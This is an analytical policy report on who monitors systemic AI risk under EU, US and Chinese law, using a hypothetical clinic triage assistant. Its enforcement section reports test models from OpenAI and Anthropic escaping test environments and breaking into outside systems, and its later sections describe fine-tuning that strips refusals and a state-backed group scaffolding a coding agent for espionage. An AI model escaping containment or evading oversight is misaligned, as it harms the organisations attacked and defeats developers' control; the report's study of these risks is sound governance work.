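# Monitoring systemic risk across all AI developers, and tracking it as deployment grows

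## What does it mean to monitor an organisation for systemic risk?

Systemic risk is a risk of harm that spreads across a society, a market or an infrastructure instead of staying with one user or firm. Economists developed the idea to explain banking crises, and lawmakers have since applied it to online platforms and artificial intelligence. In AI, most rules that use the term apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Many more organisations build products on those models, or on smaller and older ones. People disagree about whether these organisations should also monitor systemic risk, and whether anyone should monitor them. Some of the disagreement arises because people use the same words for different things.

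### One product and the companies behind it

AI products rarely come from a single company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on some 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations that supply each other with models, data, chips, computing power and money. In the paper, an organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream. The search started from 36 large model providers and could not reach private deals, so it probably misses many small downstream firms.

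A hypothetical assistant that sorts patients' messages to medical clinics by urgency could involve four organisations. A model developer trains a general language model. A cloud company runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. A software firm fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on clinic messages, writes its instructions and connects it to an appointment calendar. A clinic buys the finished assistant. The software firm is a downstream developer, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines as any actor that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a general model that someone else developed. The clinic is a deployer because it uses the system without changing it.

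The model developer can inspect the model's training data and internal workings, and it can retrain or withdraw the model. But the developer does not know how customers will use the model, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. (Terms vary between texts, and they call the software firm the "deployer" and the clinic the "user".) The cloud company sees accounts and computing load and can cut a customer off. The big cloud companies also have some influence on design, because they sell bundles of computing, deployment services and security protocols that, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), shape what downstream firms build.

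The software firm decides what the assistant may do and which tools it can reach, but it often cannot inspect the model it uses. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers what happens if the law requires such a firm to explain each of its product's predictions. The firm cannot probe the upstream model as it could its own, so it has to rely on explanations from the model's provider, and these become less trustworthy as they pass along the chain. The clinic knows best what happens when the assistant is wrong, and it can decide whether a nurse checks the ranking, but it may never hear of a weakness that the model developer found a year earlier.

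Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody in the chain has a complete picture, and they give three reasons why the organisation at the end may be unaware of a risk. Companies upstream may keep what they know confidential. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only from the way the parts interact, and so appear only once the product is in use. Better paperwork would help with confidentiality but would do little about risks that arise from interaction, which are the main reason to collect evidence during use.

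The roles also overlap. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot (Cen et al.).

### Three meanings of systemic risk

The oldest meaning of systemic risk comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces it through the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the financial system, to the law the EU passed after the 2008 crisis. That law describes a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the wider economy. Kaufman and Scott, in one of the most cited academic definitions, refer to breakdowns in an entire system rather than in its parts. Schwarcz later stressed that one event sets off successive losses from institution to institution. In all of these definitions, the connections between institutions matter more than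 the characteristics of any one institution.

The second meaning is legal and much narrower. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, point 65, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or negative effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, into the products that others build on the model. Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act but not this definition.

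The third meaning is society-wide harm from AI, whatever kind of model it comes from. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) treats systemic risks as large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies, and identifies 13 categories of such risk and 50 contributing sources from 86 papers. It presents this as following the AI Act's definition but omits the link to the most advanced capabilities, which shows how easily the meanings can be confused. The broad meaning is also weak because almost any large harm can count as systemic. Hacker and colleagues try to narrow it by asking how large the damage is, whether it exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, whether it could be irreversible, and whether it can cascade in ways that are hard to predict.

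Whether a failure of the clinic assistant counts as systemic depends on which meaning is used. Suppose that the assistant runs on an older, cheaper model, that thousands of clinics have adopted it, and that an update makes it rank a certain kind of chest pain too low. In the broad sense the failure is systemic, because the same error occurs in all these clinics at once. Hacker and colleagues would place it at the first of their four levels, where many organisations depend on a single model. In the financial sense it is systemic if it spreads between institutions, for example if emergency departments fill up and turn away patients whose own clinics never bought the product. In the AI Act's sense it is not systemic, however many people it harms, because the risk does not come from capabilities that only the most advanced models have.

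So the Act's definition leaves out most companies that build AI products, for two reasons. First, it covers only models, and most of these companies provide systems. Lee and Chaudhry (2024), in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, explain that a model is the program that supplies the intelligence, while a system adds the interface and other parts people need to use it, and that the chapter on systemic risk binds only model providers. (A firm that modifies a model heavily could count as the provider of a new one, but Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected this to catch very few.) Second, the definition covers only the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that deals with systemic risk, said they had assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. By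 comparison, a single service, Microsoft's for building on OpenAI's models, had more than 18,000 customer organisations by late 2023.

The strictness of the second limit depends on how the word "specific" is read. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a loose reading, under which the capability only has to be present in the most advanced models. They conclude that a stricter reading prevails, under which the risk must be significantly higher in those models than in less advanced ones. A danger that is equally serious in old and new models would then not qualify. Their example is fake nude images of real people, which image generators well behind the frontier can produce. They add that a model can lose its systemic status when better models appear, even though its users and dangers have not changed.

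Reach is a secondary factor in the EU's legal scheme. According to Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, systemic risks increase with both a model's capabilities and its reach. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists the link to high-impact capabilities among the "essential" characteristics of a systemic risk, and dependence on reach among the "contributing" ones. Under this scheme, a large number of users can make a systemic risk worse but cannot make an ordinary model's risk systemic.

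A lawyer may therefore say that the software firm cannot create systemic risk while a researcher says that it can, even if they agree on every fact about the firm. What such firms can do to a society is an open question only under the broad sense of the term, because the narrow sense excludes them by definition.

### Monitoring and being monitored

"Monitoring an organisation for systemic risk" can mean that the organisation does the monitoring or that somebody else monitors it. The AI Act has separate terms for the two. A provider's post-market monitoring system collects and reviews experience from the use of its products, so that the provider can correct them. A market surveillance authority is a national public body that checks products from outside.

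Article 72 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor their own products. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. Providers must gather data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, partly from deployers. If the clinic assistant counted as high-risk, the software firm would have to find out, from clinics or other sources, how often the ranking goes wrong. The aim is to check that this one product still meets its legal requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also look at how the product interacts with other AI systems, which is the article's closest requirement to monitoring systemic risk.

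Either duty can exist without the other. A company may keep careful records that no outsider reads, and an inspector may learn very little from a company that has kept none. The software firm sees only its own clinics, and it takes someone with reports from many firms to notice that the same fault has turned up in a dozen products built on the same model.

CFG, a think tank in Brussels, compared AI with other safety-critical industries and found that governments and third parties inspect those industries initially and repeatedly, whereas AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves. This is less true of the most advanced models in the EU. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to monitor their models after release and to give independent evaluators free access to them, and they normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

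Experts seem to want both kinds. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists about 27 measures in four areas of risk. Depending on the area, 70 to 86% agreed that pre-release risk assessments would be effective, and 62 to 87% agreed that pre-release third-party audits would be. The survey is weak evidence about what a small software firm should do, because it asked about providers of large general-purpose models, assumed the measures would be carried out competently, and had few respondents from industry.

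### The trigger of a rule and its content

A rule has a trigger, which is the test for whether it applies, and requirements for the organisations it covers. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, uses reach as its trigger, set at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms that meet this threshold must assess and reduce four kinds of systemic risk, including risks to elections and to minors. The AI Act's trigger for general-purpose models is capability, which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Its trigger for high-risk systems is use, a contrast that *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also draws.

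Lawmakers can combine triggers and contents in many ways, from light duties on every company that builds AI products to heavy duties on very few. Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act blurs the two by writing the trigger into the definition of the risk. They accept that a legislature may limit heavy duties by training compute, capability, release date or company size, for instance to spare small companies or to draw a clear line. But they reject the implication that models outside the limit cannot produce systemic risk. This seems right, and it leaves open who should carry which duties.

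### Continuous risk scaling assessment

"Continuous risk scaling assessment" has no settled meaning in the literature. A workable definition is repeatedly estimating how a product's risk changes as its users, queries, autonomy and connections grow, and adjusting safeguards and duties to match. "Scaling" here means the growth of a deployed product rather than the training of larger models, which is the more common meaning in AI research.

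The clinic assistant might go from serving fifty clinics to five thousand, and its queries might increase because each clinic sends it every message instead of just the overnight backlog. Its autonomy grows when it starts booking appointments without asking a nurse, and its connections grow when the firm links it to pharmacies. All of these changes can happen while the underlying model stays the same.

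Several related terms cover part of the idea. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes "continual AI risk estimation", a statistical method that treats risk as a hidden state of a system in operation and updates the estimate as evidence from use comes in. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes "rolling risk assessment", in which a company's auditors revise their priorities as risks emerge, and warns that this takes more resources than periodic planning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends sorting AI systems into risk tiers at defined points throughout their lifecycle. General risk management has long included repeated review of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most standards have monitoring and review run through every stage, although most AI-specific standards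 predate general-purpose models.

The closest legal precedent is in the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that sign it agree to assess systemic risk continuously, with lighter tests at trigger points that they may define by time, user access, the computing a model uses when it answers, or its affordances (roughly, the tools and permissions around it). The trigger points determine when to test again, not who the rule covers. "Continuous" in this sense does not require constant live measurement. The Code also lists gradually widening access, based on monitoring after release, as an example of a safeguard. However, it covers only the most advanced models, while the working definition applies to any kind of product.

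Unlike monitoring, a single test before release describes the product only as it was on that day, with the tools and users the testers had in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a deployment may gain tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. For example, a test of how well the clinic assistant ranks messages would not cover its bookings.

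Frontier developers' own safety policies take another approach, based on capability thresholds. A company names levels of dangerous capability, for example in helping to make biological weapons, and commits to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. The company may test repeatedly, so this can be a continuing process, but it measures the model, and a capability score is the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind had committed to updating its risk domains and capability levels at least once a year but had not described how a new risk discovered after release would lead to fresh risk modelling, and scored the company at 10% on that criterion. The EU's Code also requires signatories to define their risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, though they may add estimates of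 risk.

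## Which organisations must monitor systemic risk under current law?

As of December 2026, laws in Europe and the United States require very few organisations to monitor systemic risk, and nearly all of those organisations train very large models. Chinese law covers many more organisations, but it mainly regulates the content that AI services produce.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

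The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

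The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and one criterion is the number of business users. Providers that publish a smaller model for anyone to download are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

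Article 55 lists the extra duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

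Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from use and track incidents, which they could hardly do without looking at what happens after release, though it does not describe a monitoring system as Article 72 does for high-risk products. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November that monitoring a model once it is on the market is an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

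The details are in the Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Most relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

Signatories collect information after release to judge whether the model's systemic risks are still acceptable. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and code repositories for signs of misuse. The provider files the results with the AI Office in a Model Report. For its most capable models, a provider normally updates the report at least every six months. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because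 people have begun to use the model in a new way.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A provider has two days if its model has contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines start when the provider learns of its model's involvement, so they help little if it finds out late or never.

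### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose that the model behind the clinic assistant has 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and that its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is one third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the software firm fine-tunes the whole model on a million patient messages of 100 tokens each, it uses 6 × 100 billion × 100 million operations, or 6 × 10^19 FLOP. The threshold is about 55,000 times higher. To cross it, the firm would have to train on about 5.6 trillion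 tokens, far more than clinics could supply.

The Commission intends this result. In its FAQ, it calls the threshold high and says most fine-tuning and adaptation will fall below it. It also says the "vast majority" of developers can build on existing models without these obligations. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission says each case must be assessed individually.

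The threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it is one third of that, or about 1.7 × 10^26. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to modify such a model, ten times the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model, and still fall below the threshold. Few companies could afford this, and the Commission might well treat such a case differently. A more common gap is that the rule counts only training compute. The software firm uses none when it gives its assistant new tools or lets it book appointments without a nurse's approval, so these changes don't count towards the threshold.

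### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market then. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model to run its own evaluations and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

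The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but this must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used the powers that week.

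Borak (2026) reported for the news service MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Many of the questions were about copyright and training data. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after its public release. She said some providers did not receive a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

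Incidents in the summer led to a second round of questions. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies specific questions about these and other incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

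Virkkunen said the Commission asked the new questions because it still lacked an overall picture, even though the companies had filed incident reports. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing (ECO). So even the organisations with the heaviest duties and the most resources do not reliably know what their systems are doing. This could support stricter enforcement against frontier developers before anyone extends similar duties to smaller firms. It could also support collecting evidence from more places, since the organisations that the agents attacked had some of the missing information.

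Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research activities and the incidents happened during testing, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Proceedings on that basis would therefore reveal little about how strictly the Commission reads the duty to monitor a model after release.

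Enforcement of the most demanding obligations also depends on what providers report about their own models, as The Future Society and other civil society groups point out in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those reports, including the training compute figures. Without such checks, a provider could avoid these obligations by understating its compute, unless the Commission designated its model.

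### Lighter duties for other organisations in the EU

The guidelines put the lower limit of "general-purpose" at roughly 10^23 FLOP. Providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP must still keep technical documentation, give downstream firms the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. None of these duties requires them to look for harm after release. Since August 2026, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). This rule applies even to very small firms, but it doesn't require monitoring either.

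Monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, whatever the size of the model inside them. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include safety components in transport, software that scores exams or sorts job applications, and credit scoring. The clinic assistant could qualify as part of a regulated medical device or as a system for triaging emergency patients, a use the Act lists.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The software firm, as the provider, will then have to run the monitoring system described in Article 72 and report serious incidents to a national authority, usually within 15 days. The clinic, as the deployer, will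 have to follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the assistant performs. If the clinic sees a serious incident or thinks the assistant has become a risk, it will have to tell the provider and the authority.

Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system. They must send the result to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if relevant circumstances change during use. Uuk reports that this duty also applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is still consulting on the template.

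National authorities will enforce most of these rules, and the European Commission notes that enforcement depends on member states giving them enough resources. The AI Office handles systems from companies that also provide the underlying model, such as a model developer's own chatbot. It has also opened a channel for downstream firms to complain about model providers, so the software firm can report its supplier for withholding information about a weakness. But the Act does not require the firm to tell anyone about weaknesses it finds in its own product unless the assistant is high-risk.

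### State laws and voluntary commitments in the United States

In the United States, the binding rules on large-scale AI risk come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a general model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute, so a firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model is not covered. The software firm's 6 × 10^19 operations are less than a millionth of the threshold. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenues.

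SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk", which is narrower than systemic risk in the broad sense. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A ranking error that harmed one patient in each of a thousand clinics would not count, because it would not be a single incident and would not involve any of these behaviours.

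A large frontier developer must publish a framework for assessing and managing these risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Every three months by default, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. But the law does not specify how a company should monitor its models in use, so the quality of the monitoring depends mostly on what the company writes into its framework.

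New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Later amendments replaced this threshold with California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so most of the duties no longer apply to a young company with a large training budget and few customers. Large developers in New York must also publish and follow a safety framework, and they have only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

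At the federal level, AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord applies only to companies that agreed to it, regardless of their compute, users or risk. Until the standards exist, it is hard to say how much monitoring after release the auditors will expect.

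### China's filing rules

China regulates AI services much further down the supply chain. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to organisations that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including companies that provide the service through an API. The measures set no minimum for compute, revenue or users.

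In China, providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Applications that call a model that has already completed this process need only a simpler registration with a local office. By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 filed services and 105 registered applications.

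A company like the one that makes the clinic assistant might therefore have to register in China if patients used the product directly. The company might not have to register if only the clinics' staff used it, because the measures exclude organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public.

After release, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, remove it, adjust the model to prevent a repeat and report it to the authorities. It must also act against users who use the service to break the law, keep records of this, and handle complaints from the public. When the details in its filing change, the provider has ten working days to update it under the older rules on recommendation algorithms, which govern filings.

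China has shown that a state can impose monitoring duties on hundreds of ordinary AI companies. Its example is weaker evidence that such duties would detect systemic risk, because a provider that watches mainly for prohibited content will learn little about how many institutions depend on its product or what would happen to them if the product failed.

### Who is covered and who is not

| Regime | Trigger | Organisations covered | Main duties after release |
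|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (enforceable since August 2026) | Capability, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Providers of the most capable models, and the rare modifier above one third of the original compute | Assess and reduce systemic risk, track and report serious incidents; the Code adds post-market monitoring and regular reports |
| EU AI Act, other general-purpose models | Generality, roughly above 10^23 FLOP | Providers of smaller general models | Keep documentation up to date; no monitoring |
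| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Use of the system | Providers and deployers of listed uses and regulated products | Providers monitor the product and report serious incidents; deployers watch its operation and pass on problems |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers | Report critical incidents; large developers also update their framework and summarise risks from internal use |
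| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Follow a published framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
| White House accord (deadlines from December 2026) | Voluntary agreement | Six named companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors; standards for controls still to come |
| China, generative AI measures (since August 2023) | Offering a service to the public; filing if it could influence opinion | Model providers and many downstream developers | Stop and report illegal content, act on misuse, handle complaints, update filings |

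Outside China, none of these regimes requires monitoring by a company that lightly modifies someone else's model and sells the product for a use that the EU does not class as high-risk. This could include a firm that offers a coding agent or a travel-booking agent. Its duties under these laws would not increase with its number of users, unless the product also fell under the Digital Services Act as a very large platform or search engine.

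The regimes also leave out cloud companies that only run other firms' models, suppliers of the tools that connect agents to outside services, and businesses that use AI for purposes not on the EU's list. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP must produce documentation but have no monitoring duties, unless the Commission designates their model or they also provide a high-risk system.

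In the clinic example, the model developer may already have to monitor systemic risk, if its model is large enough. The software firm and the clinic may have to monitor the assistant itself from December 2027 or August 2028. The cloud company, which might be the first to notice that thousands of clinics depend on the same model, has no monitoring duty under any of these laws.

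## How can a company that trains no frontier model raise the risk?

Most companies that have no monitoring duties under current laws get their models from somebody else. Whether it is safe to leave them without these duties depends partly on how much they can change a model's dangers after receiving it. Williams and colleagues describe how a company can increase those dangers by making the model more capable or by weakening the original developer's safeguards. It may do either unintentionally. For example, a security firm that trains a model to find flaws in its customers' software also makes it better at finding flaws in other software.

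### Weakened safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run filters that check users' questions and the models' answers. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers cheaply undid the trained refusals by fine-tuning, and the models kept most of their abilities. In one case, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions, and OpenAI's checks did not catch this.

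Another of these experiments matters more for ordinary companies because it showed that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can also weaken a model's safety training. Training the clinic assistant on patients' messages could therefore make it more likely to answer dangerous questions. The firm that makes the assistant would have little reason to suspect this, because a test of how well it ranks messages would not reveal the change. The model developer would not know either, unless it tested each customer's version.

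These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since worked on sturdier safeguards. The experiments show that safeguards can be weakened by accident, but they don't measure how often this happens in products on sale today. The damage also depends on what the model can do once its refusals are gone. Williams and colleagues think modifying a highly capable model is more likely to create an unacceptable risk, though they add that a heavily enhanced weaker model could in theory create one too.

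### More capability from the same model

A downstream developer can improve a model's results in several ways. Williams and colleagues list giving it tools such as a search engine, prompting it to reason step by step, and writing software that coordinates several copies of it. The developer can also have the model produce several answers and pick the best, or fine-tune it on better data, including data the model generated.

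Davidson and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Williams and colleagues, compared such techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a new tool raises a model's test score as much as multiplying training compute by five would, its gain is 5. Most techniques in the study had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

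Suppose a company fine-tunes a model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and on some tasks this improves performance as much as five times the training compute would. On those tasks, the model now performs like one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. But the fine-tuning might have used only 1% of the original compute, or 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 33 times too little to make the company the provider of a new model under the European Commission's one-third rule. The example somewhat overstates the effect of fine-tuning, since a gain on one kind of test may not carry over to other tasks, especially dangerous ones. Still, it shows why training compute is a poor measure of what a product can do.

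Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model. They divide these gains into three kinds by source, which can be computing at the time of use, surrounding software, or restricted data and equipment. They argue that such gains make it harder for the original developer to find out before release what others will be able to do with its model. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and their argument would move some responsibility from companies like it to others. But they do not want to replace model testing, and much of their evidence comes from outside the company.

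### Computing at the time of use

A language model can work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers a question, or it can attempt the question many times and combine the results. Both methods use more computing power with each use, but they require no retraining. They became much more effective in late 2024, when developers began to use reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) to produce models that reason at length.

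Goemans and colleagues point to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model with about 4 billion parameters. It performed on par with larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini at its "high" setting, when it used recursive self-aggregation, a new technique in which a model repeatedly merges its own candidate solutions into better ones. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

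The technique let a very small Qwen model catch up with o3-mini, which is a striking result for a model of that size. But o3-mini was a mid-sized model, reduced from a larger one and released in January 2025, so the technique did not bring Qwen to the frontier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that compute used when running a model can replace training compute only within limits.

The effect is also large in the newest models. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that raising Claude Opus 5.5 from its lowest effort setting to its highest increased the cost per task from $0.98 to $10.04 and the score on the firm's general index from 35 to 58. The best open models then available for download scored 32. The setting a customer chooses can therefore determine whether the model is slightly better than the free alternatives or the best in the world.

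A developer's test result is thus valid only for the amount of computing the testers used. A customer who uses ten times as much may get abilities the testers never saw. According to Goemans and colleagues, developers increasingly respond by asking what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, instead of looking for its absolute limit. Goemans and colleagues also think gains from extra computing are the easiest kind to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computing and performance.

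### Software around the model

The second kind of gain comes from tools, elaborate instructions and scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies. An early example is Big Sleep, a Google system that connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent built on a language model to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

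Google also develops frontier models, so Big Sleep alone is weak evidence about companies that don't. But Goemans and colleagues cite four projects in which outside teams built systems that find vulnerabilities automatically. One, by the security firm DarkNavy, uses several cooperating agents. These systems help defenders repair software, but the same ability is useful to attackers. In autumn 2025, a group backed by the Chinese state built its own complex scaffold around Claude Code, a coding agent from the frontier developer Anthropic, and used it for cyber espionage.

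Building a scaffold takes some expertise and computing, but it costs far less than training a frontier model, and anyone can copy a good design once it is published. As models improve, simple additions seem to help less, while complex ones can help more. The most effective scaffold for a new model may therefore not exist yet when the developer tests it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public code repositories, research papers and agent leaderboards after release, and test their models again when somebody finds a better technique. Developers would find published designs this way, but not those that a company or an attacker keeps private.

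### Restricted data and equipment

The third kind of gain comes from resources that the developer and its testers lack. Goemans and colleagues give mostly governmental examples: expertise in nuclear physics, data on enhanced pathogens, lists of undisclosed software flaws, and specialised hardware. A model that gives harmless answers in the developer's tests might be dangerous when combined with classified plans for a weapon.

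The evidence here is thin. Goemans and colleagues mention a growing number of partnerships between AI developers and national security bodies. This suggests that governments want to combine their assets with AI models, but it does not show what the combination can do. The only figure Goemans and colleagues give, taken from Davidson and colleagues, is an improvement equivalent to a thousandfold increase in training compute. That figure is for specialised datasets in general, not secret ones, and is far above the typical gains Davidson and colleagues report.

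The developer cannot run a realistic test without access to the asset. It could test jointly with the government that holds the asset, but the results would be hard to apply to assets held by others. But few organisations hold such assets, so this kind of gain gives little reason to monitor thousands of ordinary companies.

### Models that anyone can download

A company can make most of these changes to any model, but it has the most freedom with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this for copies that run elsewhere, and users can often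 easily undo the training that makes the model refuse requests. AISI tested two leading open models on cyberattack tasks and found that safeguards hardly interfered.

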